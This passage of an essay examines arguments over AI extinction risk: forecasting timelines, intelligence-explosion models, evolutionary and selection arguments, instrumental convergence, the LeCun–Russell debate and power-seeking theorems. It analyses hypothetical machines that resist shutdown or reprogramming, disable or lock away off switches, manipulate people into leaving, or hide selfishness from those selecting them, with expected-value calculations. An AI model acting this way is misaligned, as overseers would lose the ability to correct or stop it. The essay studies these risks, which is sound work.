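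Even careful forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. In early 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave 2027 as his median date for general AI. He later moved it to 2028, and by August 2025 to the end of 2029. The Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, had described AI research automating itself in 2027. By December, the Project's revised model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 (2026) reports the new dates as May 2031 for the full automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, which are later partly because the model now allows for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

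In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved back to an earlier date, from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements suggested that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also decided, based on his judgement of one impressive model, that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three. Lowering this requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would.

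Other forecasters may now be underestimating the pace of progress. In spring 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. The horizon would reach 3.4 hours by December if it doubled about every seven months, and would pass 6 hours if it doubled every four. The experts expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, the superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037, but if it doubled every four months, it would get there early in 2027.

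Most of these errors come from assuming that a trend would continue, or that it would stop, when nobody knew how long it would last. A reasonable person should therefore treat a wide range of dates as plausible. This uncertainty does not favour the sceptics, because the range includes early dates as well as late ones.

### Who is qualified to worry

Calo repeated some critics' explanation for the alarm, that it came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom who had never worked in AI. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) had made a similar point about Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and turned to Etzioni for an AI researcher's view.

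The claim was an exaggeration even then. Dafoe and Russell list Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks, and all four helped found computing or AI. Calo himself named Russell in a footnote as one of a "handful" of worried experts, and said he had attended several events where established computer scientists took some version of the doomsday scenario seriously.

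That view became untenable in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The statement is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. In 2015 Bengio had worried about fear-mongering. He has since said that researchers expected such AI in "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

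Critics then changed their complaint to a suspicion that company leaders were exaggerating the power of their products, or seeking regulation that would burden competitors. This is a fair reason to discount what executives say, but it does not apply to most professors and is hard to apply to people who quit their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt".

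Other insiders supported him. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several researchers' estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated or slowed the technology. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

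Such numbers are personal judgements, and their spread shows how little they rest on measurement. Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. People who speak to journalists about extinction are also unlikely to be typical of the field. The AI Impacts survey is a better guide, although only a tenth of those invited replied. Its question covered human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher may give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about more immediate problems such as deepfakes.

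Worry and doubt are therefore both common among AI researchers. Neither is strong evidence, because people who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Dafoe and Russell tell the story as a warning against confident denials. Herbert Simon, also an expert in his field, wrongly predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, so experts' confident promises deserve equal caution.

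### How progress could speed up

Forecasts based on past trends mostly describe a world in which people do AI research. If AI takes over that research, the pace of progress could change abruptly. A simple model shows what such a change depends on.

Suppose that AI does all AI research, and that a system with twice the ability does research twice as fast. Suppose also that good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so that each doubling of ability takes 2ᵇ times as much research as the one before. The next doubling requires 2ᵇ times the work at twice the speed, so if the last one took a time T, the next takes

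T × 2ᵇ / 2 = T × 2ᵇ⁻¹.

The outcome depends on whether b is above or below 1. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| b | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.8 years |

When b is 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the work. When b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so even infinitely many would take only 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. No real machine can improve without limit, so something outside the model, such as the supply of chips or the laws of physics, must stop the process. But the model gives no reason to think that it would stop near the human level.

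This matters for Etzioni's later argument that certain achievements would act like canaries in a coal mine, warning us before human-level AI arrived and leaving ample time to design off-switches. In the b = 0.5 case, someone who took the fifth doubling as the warning would wait almost three years for it and then have about seven months left before the model's limit.

The model's assumption that doubling AI's ability doubles the pace of research is generous, because research also requires experiments, which take time and use scarce chips however clever the experimenter is. If doubling ability multiplies the pace by only 2ᵃ, each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the last, so doubling times shrink only if a is greater than b. If both are 0.5, doubling times stay constant and there is no explosion.

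### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most careful case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He uses "singularity hypothesis" to mean the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He thinks this requires very fast growth over a long period, a claim unusual enough to need strong evidence. He argues that its defenders have not provided that evidence, and gives several reasons to expect slower growth.

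One obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but economists have found that by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were about twenty doublings in that period, so the research needed grew by only about 15% from one to the next, which puts b near 0.2 in the model. Progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, provided that the gains add enough to the pace of research.

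Thorstad's better argument is that improvements may not add enough intelligence. He points out that intelligence has not grown in proportion to the things engineers know how to improve. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce fairly steady gains in performance. In the model, b is low for chips, but a could be even lower, because a chip with twice the density does not make its designers twice as fast. A machine that designs chips itself might have a much higher a, but nobody has measured that.

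He also stresses bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Even if AI does 80% of the work instantly, research is only 5 times as fast, because people still have to do the other 20%. This is a good reason to expect modest effects from partial automation. But large effects could also arrive late and suddenly. The limit is 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%, and at 100% people are no longer a bottleneck, though experiments and chips may be. We should therefore expect a long period in which automation seems to make little difference, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

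### The evidence from 2026

AI companies already automate a good deal of their own work. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that it completed successfully.

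None of these figures measures speed. Code is one part of research, and supervising a task still takes a person's time. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and without supervision, the formula would give a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. It is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress.

In November METR published its own estimate, based on work inside Anthropic. METR thought the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was then making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The two findings may both be right, because METR's range includes figures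 well below two and a rate measured at one moment may not be sustained.

A constant speed-up of 1.7 times would fit ten years of progress into about six, but an explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. The shortening of METR's doubling time from seven months to about four looks like such growth, but spending on chips and staff was also rising, which could have the same effect without any self-improvement. Some experimental systems do improve themselves in a limited way. The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes and tests changes to its own code, including changes that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

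Researchers who have reviewed this evidence disagree about how much to infer from it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judges that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that some forecasters overreacted to METR's estimate, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates, so plans should also allow for a much longer wait. Someone who shares his view can reasonably bet against 2027, but can't agree with Calo that there is no such danger in anything like the foreseeable future.

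## Does the wish to dominate have to be built in?

If AI may soon be doing its own research, sceptics have to rely more on the claim that machines would have no motive to dominate. Calo stated this claim in one sentence and cited LeCun's remark about testosterone. LeCun has since developed the remark into an argument about evolution, which gives a reason to expect that machines will not want power unless someone makes them want it.

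### An inheritance from evolution

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it comes from natural selection, which wired the instinct to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them win rank, so we easily assume that anything intelligent wants rank. But intelligence does not create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

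LeCun and Zador support this by comparing animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live largely alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males fight only occasionally, over access to females. Because males and females of the same species have similar intelligence but behave very differently, LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

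Pinker argues along the same lines in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He says that being smart is different from wanting something, and that we confuse the two because humans, the intelligent species we know best, are the product of a competitive process. He also complains that people who predict doom model AI on "alpha-male psychology", and so on men, the more aggressive half of the species.

In 2023 LeCun added examples from human life. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* reproduces a report of an interview in which LeCun said that if the smartest people wanted to dominate, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. In posts collected in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that political, business and military leaders often have staff smarter than themselves and don't feel threatened. The Decoder's *Apex species* reports that he expects even superhuman AI to behave like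 a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

These examples do show that intelligence doesn't bring a taste for power. Bostrom would agree, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. He and LeCun disagree about whether an agent with no taste for power could still have a reason to seek it. Einstein turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952, which fits LeCun's description of him. But in 1939 he signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take an interest in uranium research, because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He had no wish to rule, but he wanted to influence a government for a purpose. Similarly, companies clear orangutans' forests to grow palm oil without any wish to dominate orangutans.

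The example of the loyal adviser has a different weakness. Advisers obey partly because they depend on a salary, the law and the cooperation of colleagues, and a few have replaced their leaders when those restraints failed. LeCun instead says that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit", which engineers would have to build in. Calo's claim was different, that a superintelligence would be harmless unless someone programmed it to be dangerous.

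### Could selection supply the drive?

The evolutionary argument also depends on AI systems not going through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will. Biologists, following Richard Lewontin, usually give three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more descendants than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and AI systems differ from one another, developers copy the features of successful ones, and the less successful ones disappear.

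Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI systems that few people would choose without that pressure. Suppose that most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. The second instruction leaves more options open, so those agents will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy them even if nobody wants a ruthless machine.

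Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean something broader than wanting power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, counts any trait that expands the influence of AIs at people's expense as selfish. By that definition, the paper says, an AI that helps people develop cleverer but less intelligible AIs has behaved selfishly, even if it was only doing its job. This broad definition makes selfish AI easier to predict, but an AI that is selfish in this sense may not want to dominate.

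In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection produces selfishness only when it is blind. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people decide which animals breed. Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions, as wolves do, but breeders kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from reproducing, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. Similarly, companies decide which AI systems to copy and release, and they have reasons to discard the ones that alarm their customers. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because people can also select for viciousness deliberately, as they did with fighting dogs, and an army might want an AI equivalent.

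Competition need not undermine this control. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines were competing for customers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements helped to drive the airline into bankruptcy. The comparison works best for faults that people can see, such as those that cause plane crashes. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught will seem to its owner to be doing its job well.

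A small calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose that ruthless agents earn slightly more than honest ones, so companies make 5% more copies of them in each generation. If ruthless agents start as 1% of the total, they will make up half of it after about 94 generations. But if inspectors find and remove 10% of them in each generation, the ratio of ruthless to honest agents is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 each time, and the ruthless agents die out. The same happens at any detection rate above just under 5%. In effect, Hendrycks expects detection to fall below the level needed to stop ruthless agents from spreading, and Boudry and Friederich expect it to stay above that level.

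*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), by two biologists and an AI researcher, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they doubt that breeding is as safe as it sounds. Farmers can select cattle for milk or meat without affecting their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other animals. In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. By the usual statistical standard, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses.

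Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that more intelligence does not bring a wish to escape. Chess computers have been improving for decades and are no harder to control. He also denies that the many companies and hobbyists modifying AI systems amount to blind selection. Medieval farmers also domesticated their crops without a central plan. He expects some AI systems to "go feral" eventually, copying themselves without human supervision, and agrees that this would be dangerous. But he compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe.

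The biologists want stricter control than medieval farmers had. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think humans must have absolute central control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot enforce the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other.

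Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument about selection for now, because people still choose which models to train and release. But their case has a gap that they partly acknowledge, because a clever AI could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that this explanation is circular, since the AI would have to be selfish already. It would be circular if blind selection were the only possible source of selfishness. Boudry does claim in his later essay that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The instrumental convergence thesis offers a third source, which *The Selfish Machine?* deliberately sets aside.

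### Wanting control as a means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. It would do this because it was pursuing a goal, even if nobody had programmed the behaviour in. Boudry and Friederich quote his qualification that AIs will have a strong drive to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise".

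Boudry is right that ordinary chess computers do not behave like this, but they are not a fair test, because their only possible actions are moves on the board, which cannot affect the power supply. Omohundro's robot can act in the world and understands that it cannot win games if it is switched off.

With his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom extended this reasoning from chess to almost any final goal. Stuart Russell summed up the point with the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead.

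The robot's incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose that a successful delivery is worth 1 and that there is a 1% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. If it ignores the switch, its expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

If the machine can disable the switch with no downside, doing so raises its expected value from 0.99 to 1. A machine that always picks the option with the highest expected value will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no liking for control. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Here, an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected value, and a different account might give a different answer.

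The same calculation shows how to remove the incentive. If the designers subtract a penalty c whenever the robot interferes with the switch, interference is worth 1 − c. The robot leaves the switch alone if

1 − c < 0.99,

which is true whenever c is greater than 0.01. Nobody disputes this arithmetic. Whether designers can rely on a penalty like this outside the example was the main subject of a public argument in 2019.

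### The argument on Facebook

The debate began on Facebook, where LeCun shared the article he wrote with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments. One reader raised instrumental convergence, giving the example of an AI that is told to make as much money as possible on the stock market and resists being shut down. Russell then gave the coffee example as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person, the best plan includes pressing it.

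Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. A competent designer would include a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, as education and laws do for people.
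4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are vulnerable to viruses that have no intelligence at all.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Zador disputed that switching off the person was the best plan. He argued that people might retaliate, or send their own robots to protect the victim, so an attack could stop the robot from delivering the coffee. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in many gentler ways, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell replied that the plan was the best one in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

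Zador's point about retaliation is a good one, but it depends on how strong the robot is. If attacking the person carries a 5% risk of losing the coffee, the robot does better to accept the 1% risk from the switch. If the robot becomes strong enough to cut that 5% to 0.5%, attacking becomes the better option, even though its goal has not changed. A weak machine may therefore behave well only because it is weak, and its good record would be poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

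LeCun compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to think anyone would leave out the brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi likewise asked why anyone would build machines that did not share our values, although she called aligning values a research challenge. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

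Russell replied to Rossi that people build such machines all the time, and gave the example of social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since people had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

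Both LeCun and Russell can cite the Facebook case. It weakens LeCun's second answer, because engineers who were not unbelievably stupid still chose an objective that they later had to replace. It supports his third, because they were able to replace it. But the software that ranked posts could not foresee the change or prevent it, and Russell is worried about systems that could.

Bengio said in summary that the disagreement was about whether people could handle machines whose goals differed from their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, much as some image generators learn from a second network that evaluates their output. Bengio, an expert on that method, warned that such evaluating networks tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against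 a fixed one eventually produces only a single kind of output.

LeCun also argued that nobody could build an existential threat by accident, because "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since companies pursuing profit had helped to cause it though nobody designed it as a threat. LeCun thought this was a problem for law and economics, not AI as such. He pointed out that the AI systems of the time were not autonomous, because engineers trained them in advance and they then carried out their task without regard to any objective. That description was reasonable in 2019, but it is less convincing as an answer now that companies sell agents that work on a task for hours.

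By the end, LeCun thought they might agree on quite a lot, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. In his last comment, Bengio explained that he was still concerned because more powerful agents can more easily exploit a badly written objective, and each mistake does more damage and leaves people less time to react.

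### When safeguard terms work

In the coffee example, LeCun is right that a safeguard term solves the problem. The designers know what the coffee is worth, how likely the robot is to be switched off and how it might interfere, so they can set a large enough penalty. All three are harder to know for a machine that does open-ended work in the world.

The penalty needed to deter interference depends on how much the machine stands to lose. Suppose the robot must bring one coffee a day for a year, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. It can expect to deliver about 96 coffees. If it disables the switch on the first morning, it will deliver 365. Interference now gains it about 269 coffees, so a penalty of 0.01, or even 100, no longer deters it. LeCun's first answer fails here too, because the robot's job isn't finished until the year ends. In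 the debate he called instrumental subgoals "much weaker drives" than hardwired ones. That is correct for a single coffee, but the strength of an instrumental drive depends on how much the agent could gain by following it.

Designers could simply make the penalty enormous, so they are more likely to go wrong by leaving something out. Suppose they set a penalty of 0.05 for disabling a person and do not think of anything else. For a single coffee, the robot's options might look like this:

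| What the robot does | Chance of delivering the coffee | Penalty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 99% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Disables the person | 100% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Talks the person into leaving early | 99.5% | 0 | 0.995 |
| Locks the door to the room with the switch | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The robot locks the door. If the designers penalize that, it talks the person into leaving. A simple calculation illustrates Mallah's objection about caveats. If there are 20 ways to interfere, and the designers have an independent 95% chance of thinking of each one, the chance that they think of all 20 is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The robot needs only one that they missed, and a cleverer robot will know of more ways than its designers do.

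A better safeguard would penalise any action that makes people less likely to switch the robot off, whatever the method. That would cover locked doors, persuasion and methods that nobody has thought of. But making excellent coffee also makes people less likely to switch the robot off, so the rule would punish it for doing its job well. The designers would have to distinguish earning people's approval from manipulating them, which is difficult even when only people are involved.

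LeCun's third answer is meant to deal with such gaps, since designers who can add terms later do not have to foresee everything. This works if the machine allows the change, but a robot whose only goal is to make coffee has the same reason to stop people from reprogramming it to make tea as to stop them from switching it off. The designers' first safeguard must therefore protect their ability to add more, and they have to get it right before the machine is powerful enough to resist. Separately, they have to make sure that the machine has learned the objective they wrote down.

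Russell's proposal was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something that it doesn't. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that bringing the coffee is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth −5. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it lets a well-informed person stop it in the harmful case, the expected value is 0.9. Russell and his colleagues analysed this kind of situation in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of what people want. If it is sure that the coffee is wanted and thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off by mistake, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 and disabling it is worth 1, so it again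 has a reason to disable the switch.

### Must an agent keep its goals?

LeCun would have less reason to fear machines that resist new objectives if rational agents had no reason to keep their present ones. Omohundro and Bostrom both thought they did, because a machine that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disagree. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent is irrational about means only if it fails to take a means required for a goal it has. While a machine still has the goal of making paperclips, it is not failing to pursue it, and once it has abandoned the goal, it has no such goal to fail. Abandoning the goal is therefore never a failure of this kind. Someone might still call the change irrational, for instance because paperclips are worth wanting, but that is a judgement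 about ends, and the instrumental convergence thesis is only about means.

The objection depends on how an agent values the future. Suppose that a machine makes 100 paperclips a day, has ten days left, and could change itself this morning into a machine that wants and makes staples. If it judges every future day by the values it has now, keeping its goal scores 1,000 and changing it scores zero. If it judges each day by the values it will have on that day, both choices score 1,000 and it has no reason to prefer either. In a comment on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the LessWrong post about the paper, one reader argued that AIs may well be of the first kind. He wrote this as

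E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)],

the expected total value of all future states sₜ according to V₀, the agent's values at the start. People are roughly like this, he said, current AIs seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. Another commenter thought that the dispute was only about the word "goal". Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he cares about whether murders happen and not only about acting on whatever he happens to want at the time. The commenter's fear is of machines that care about something in that way.

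Southan, Ward and Semler have shown that being rational about means does not force an agent to protect its goals. This suggests that designers might be able to build capable machines that accept correction, but it does not show that the machines people actually build will do so. The result also does not apply to the coffee example, because the robot there wants the same thing throughout and needs only to stay switched on.

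### How many experts knew the argument

Many AI researchers have never studied this debate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract misstates the 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, so many researchers accept something like the conclusion without being familiar with the term.

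People who knew the idea well were less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own (29% versus 41%). They were also less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it could also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Unfamiliarity does not explain LeCun's view. In the 2019 debate he said he understood the argument perfectly well, but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to leave out the safeguards.

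## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The coffee robot shows that one goal can give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. But one example can't establish Bostrom's thesis, which is about nearly all goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to prove it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to settle whether fears of power-seeking machines come only from treating machines like people, as LeCun and Zador had suggested. They proved that, in a standard model of decision-making, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

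### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process, the kind that Russell used for his coffee example. It has a finite number of states, which are the situations the agent can be in. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, and chance sometimes affects which one. Each state also has a reward, a number for how good that state is given the agent's goal. A different goal is a different assignment of rewards to states.

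A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is. A reward that is t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, so if γ is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth. The agent chooses the plan with the largest total,

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where R(s₀) is the reward of its present state, R(s₁) that of the next one, and so on. Turner and his co-authors assume that it always finds the best plan.

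They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If V*(s, γ) is the largest total the agent can get starting from state s, the power of that state is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E means the average over all the rewards the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

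If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can step into any of three permanent states will pick the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4. With nine permanent states, power rises to 0.9. By this measure, money increases an agent's power and handcuffs reduce it, but the formula has no term for authority over anyone else.

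### One end state against three

In a simple example, a machine can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and later settle permanently in one of three other states, A, B or C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to the four end states at random, which can happen in 24 ways. If the machine is very patient, it cares only about where it ends up, because any reward it collects on the way is tiny compared with the endless stream of rewards at the end. It therefore prefers shutdown only when shutdown has the reward of 4, which is true in 6 of the 24 cases, or one in four.

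The proof works by swapping rewards. Take any case in which shutdown is best, and exchange its reward with A's. Now A is best. Each of the 6 cases that favour shutdown has a partner that favours A, and the remaining 12 cases favour B or C. The actual numbers don't matter, as long as they all differ. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which every shuffled version of a goal has one vote. They prove two main results:

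1. **States with more options have more power under most reward assignments.** If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, the state with more options wins at least as many votes as it loses.
2. **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose that one action leads to a region that includes a copy of the region another action leads to, and that the agent has no other way into either. The action that leads to the larger region is then the best choice in at least as many shuffles.

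Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues add a result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend not to settle in any one particular permanent state, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour dodging the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

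The size of the effect depends on how many alternatives there are and how patient the agent is. With 99 other end states, a patient agent would prefer shutdown in one case in a hundred. An agent with no patience would look only one step ahead, compare shutdown with the junction, and choose shutdown in half of cases.

The agents in these theorems have no survival instinct and no evolutionary history, so the theorems refute the idea that a machine could avoid shutdown only if it had such an instinct. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't establish how a real machine would behave. The theorems assume that agents see everything relevant and plan perfectly, whereas in real tasks some information is hidden, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also give equal weight to every way of shuffling rewards among outcomes, although designers try to choose good goals.

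Even in the model, an agent does not always do best by seeking power. Suppose it can settle in X, Y or Z. One road leads to X and continues to Y and Z, while a shorter road leads only to Y and Z. The road through X gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because it keeps all three places within reach. But it is the better road only if X has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the shorter road gets the agent to the best place sooner. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures to show that their theorems are not true simply by definition.

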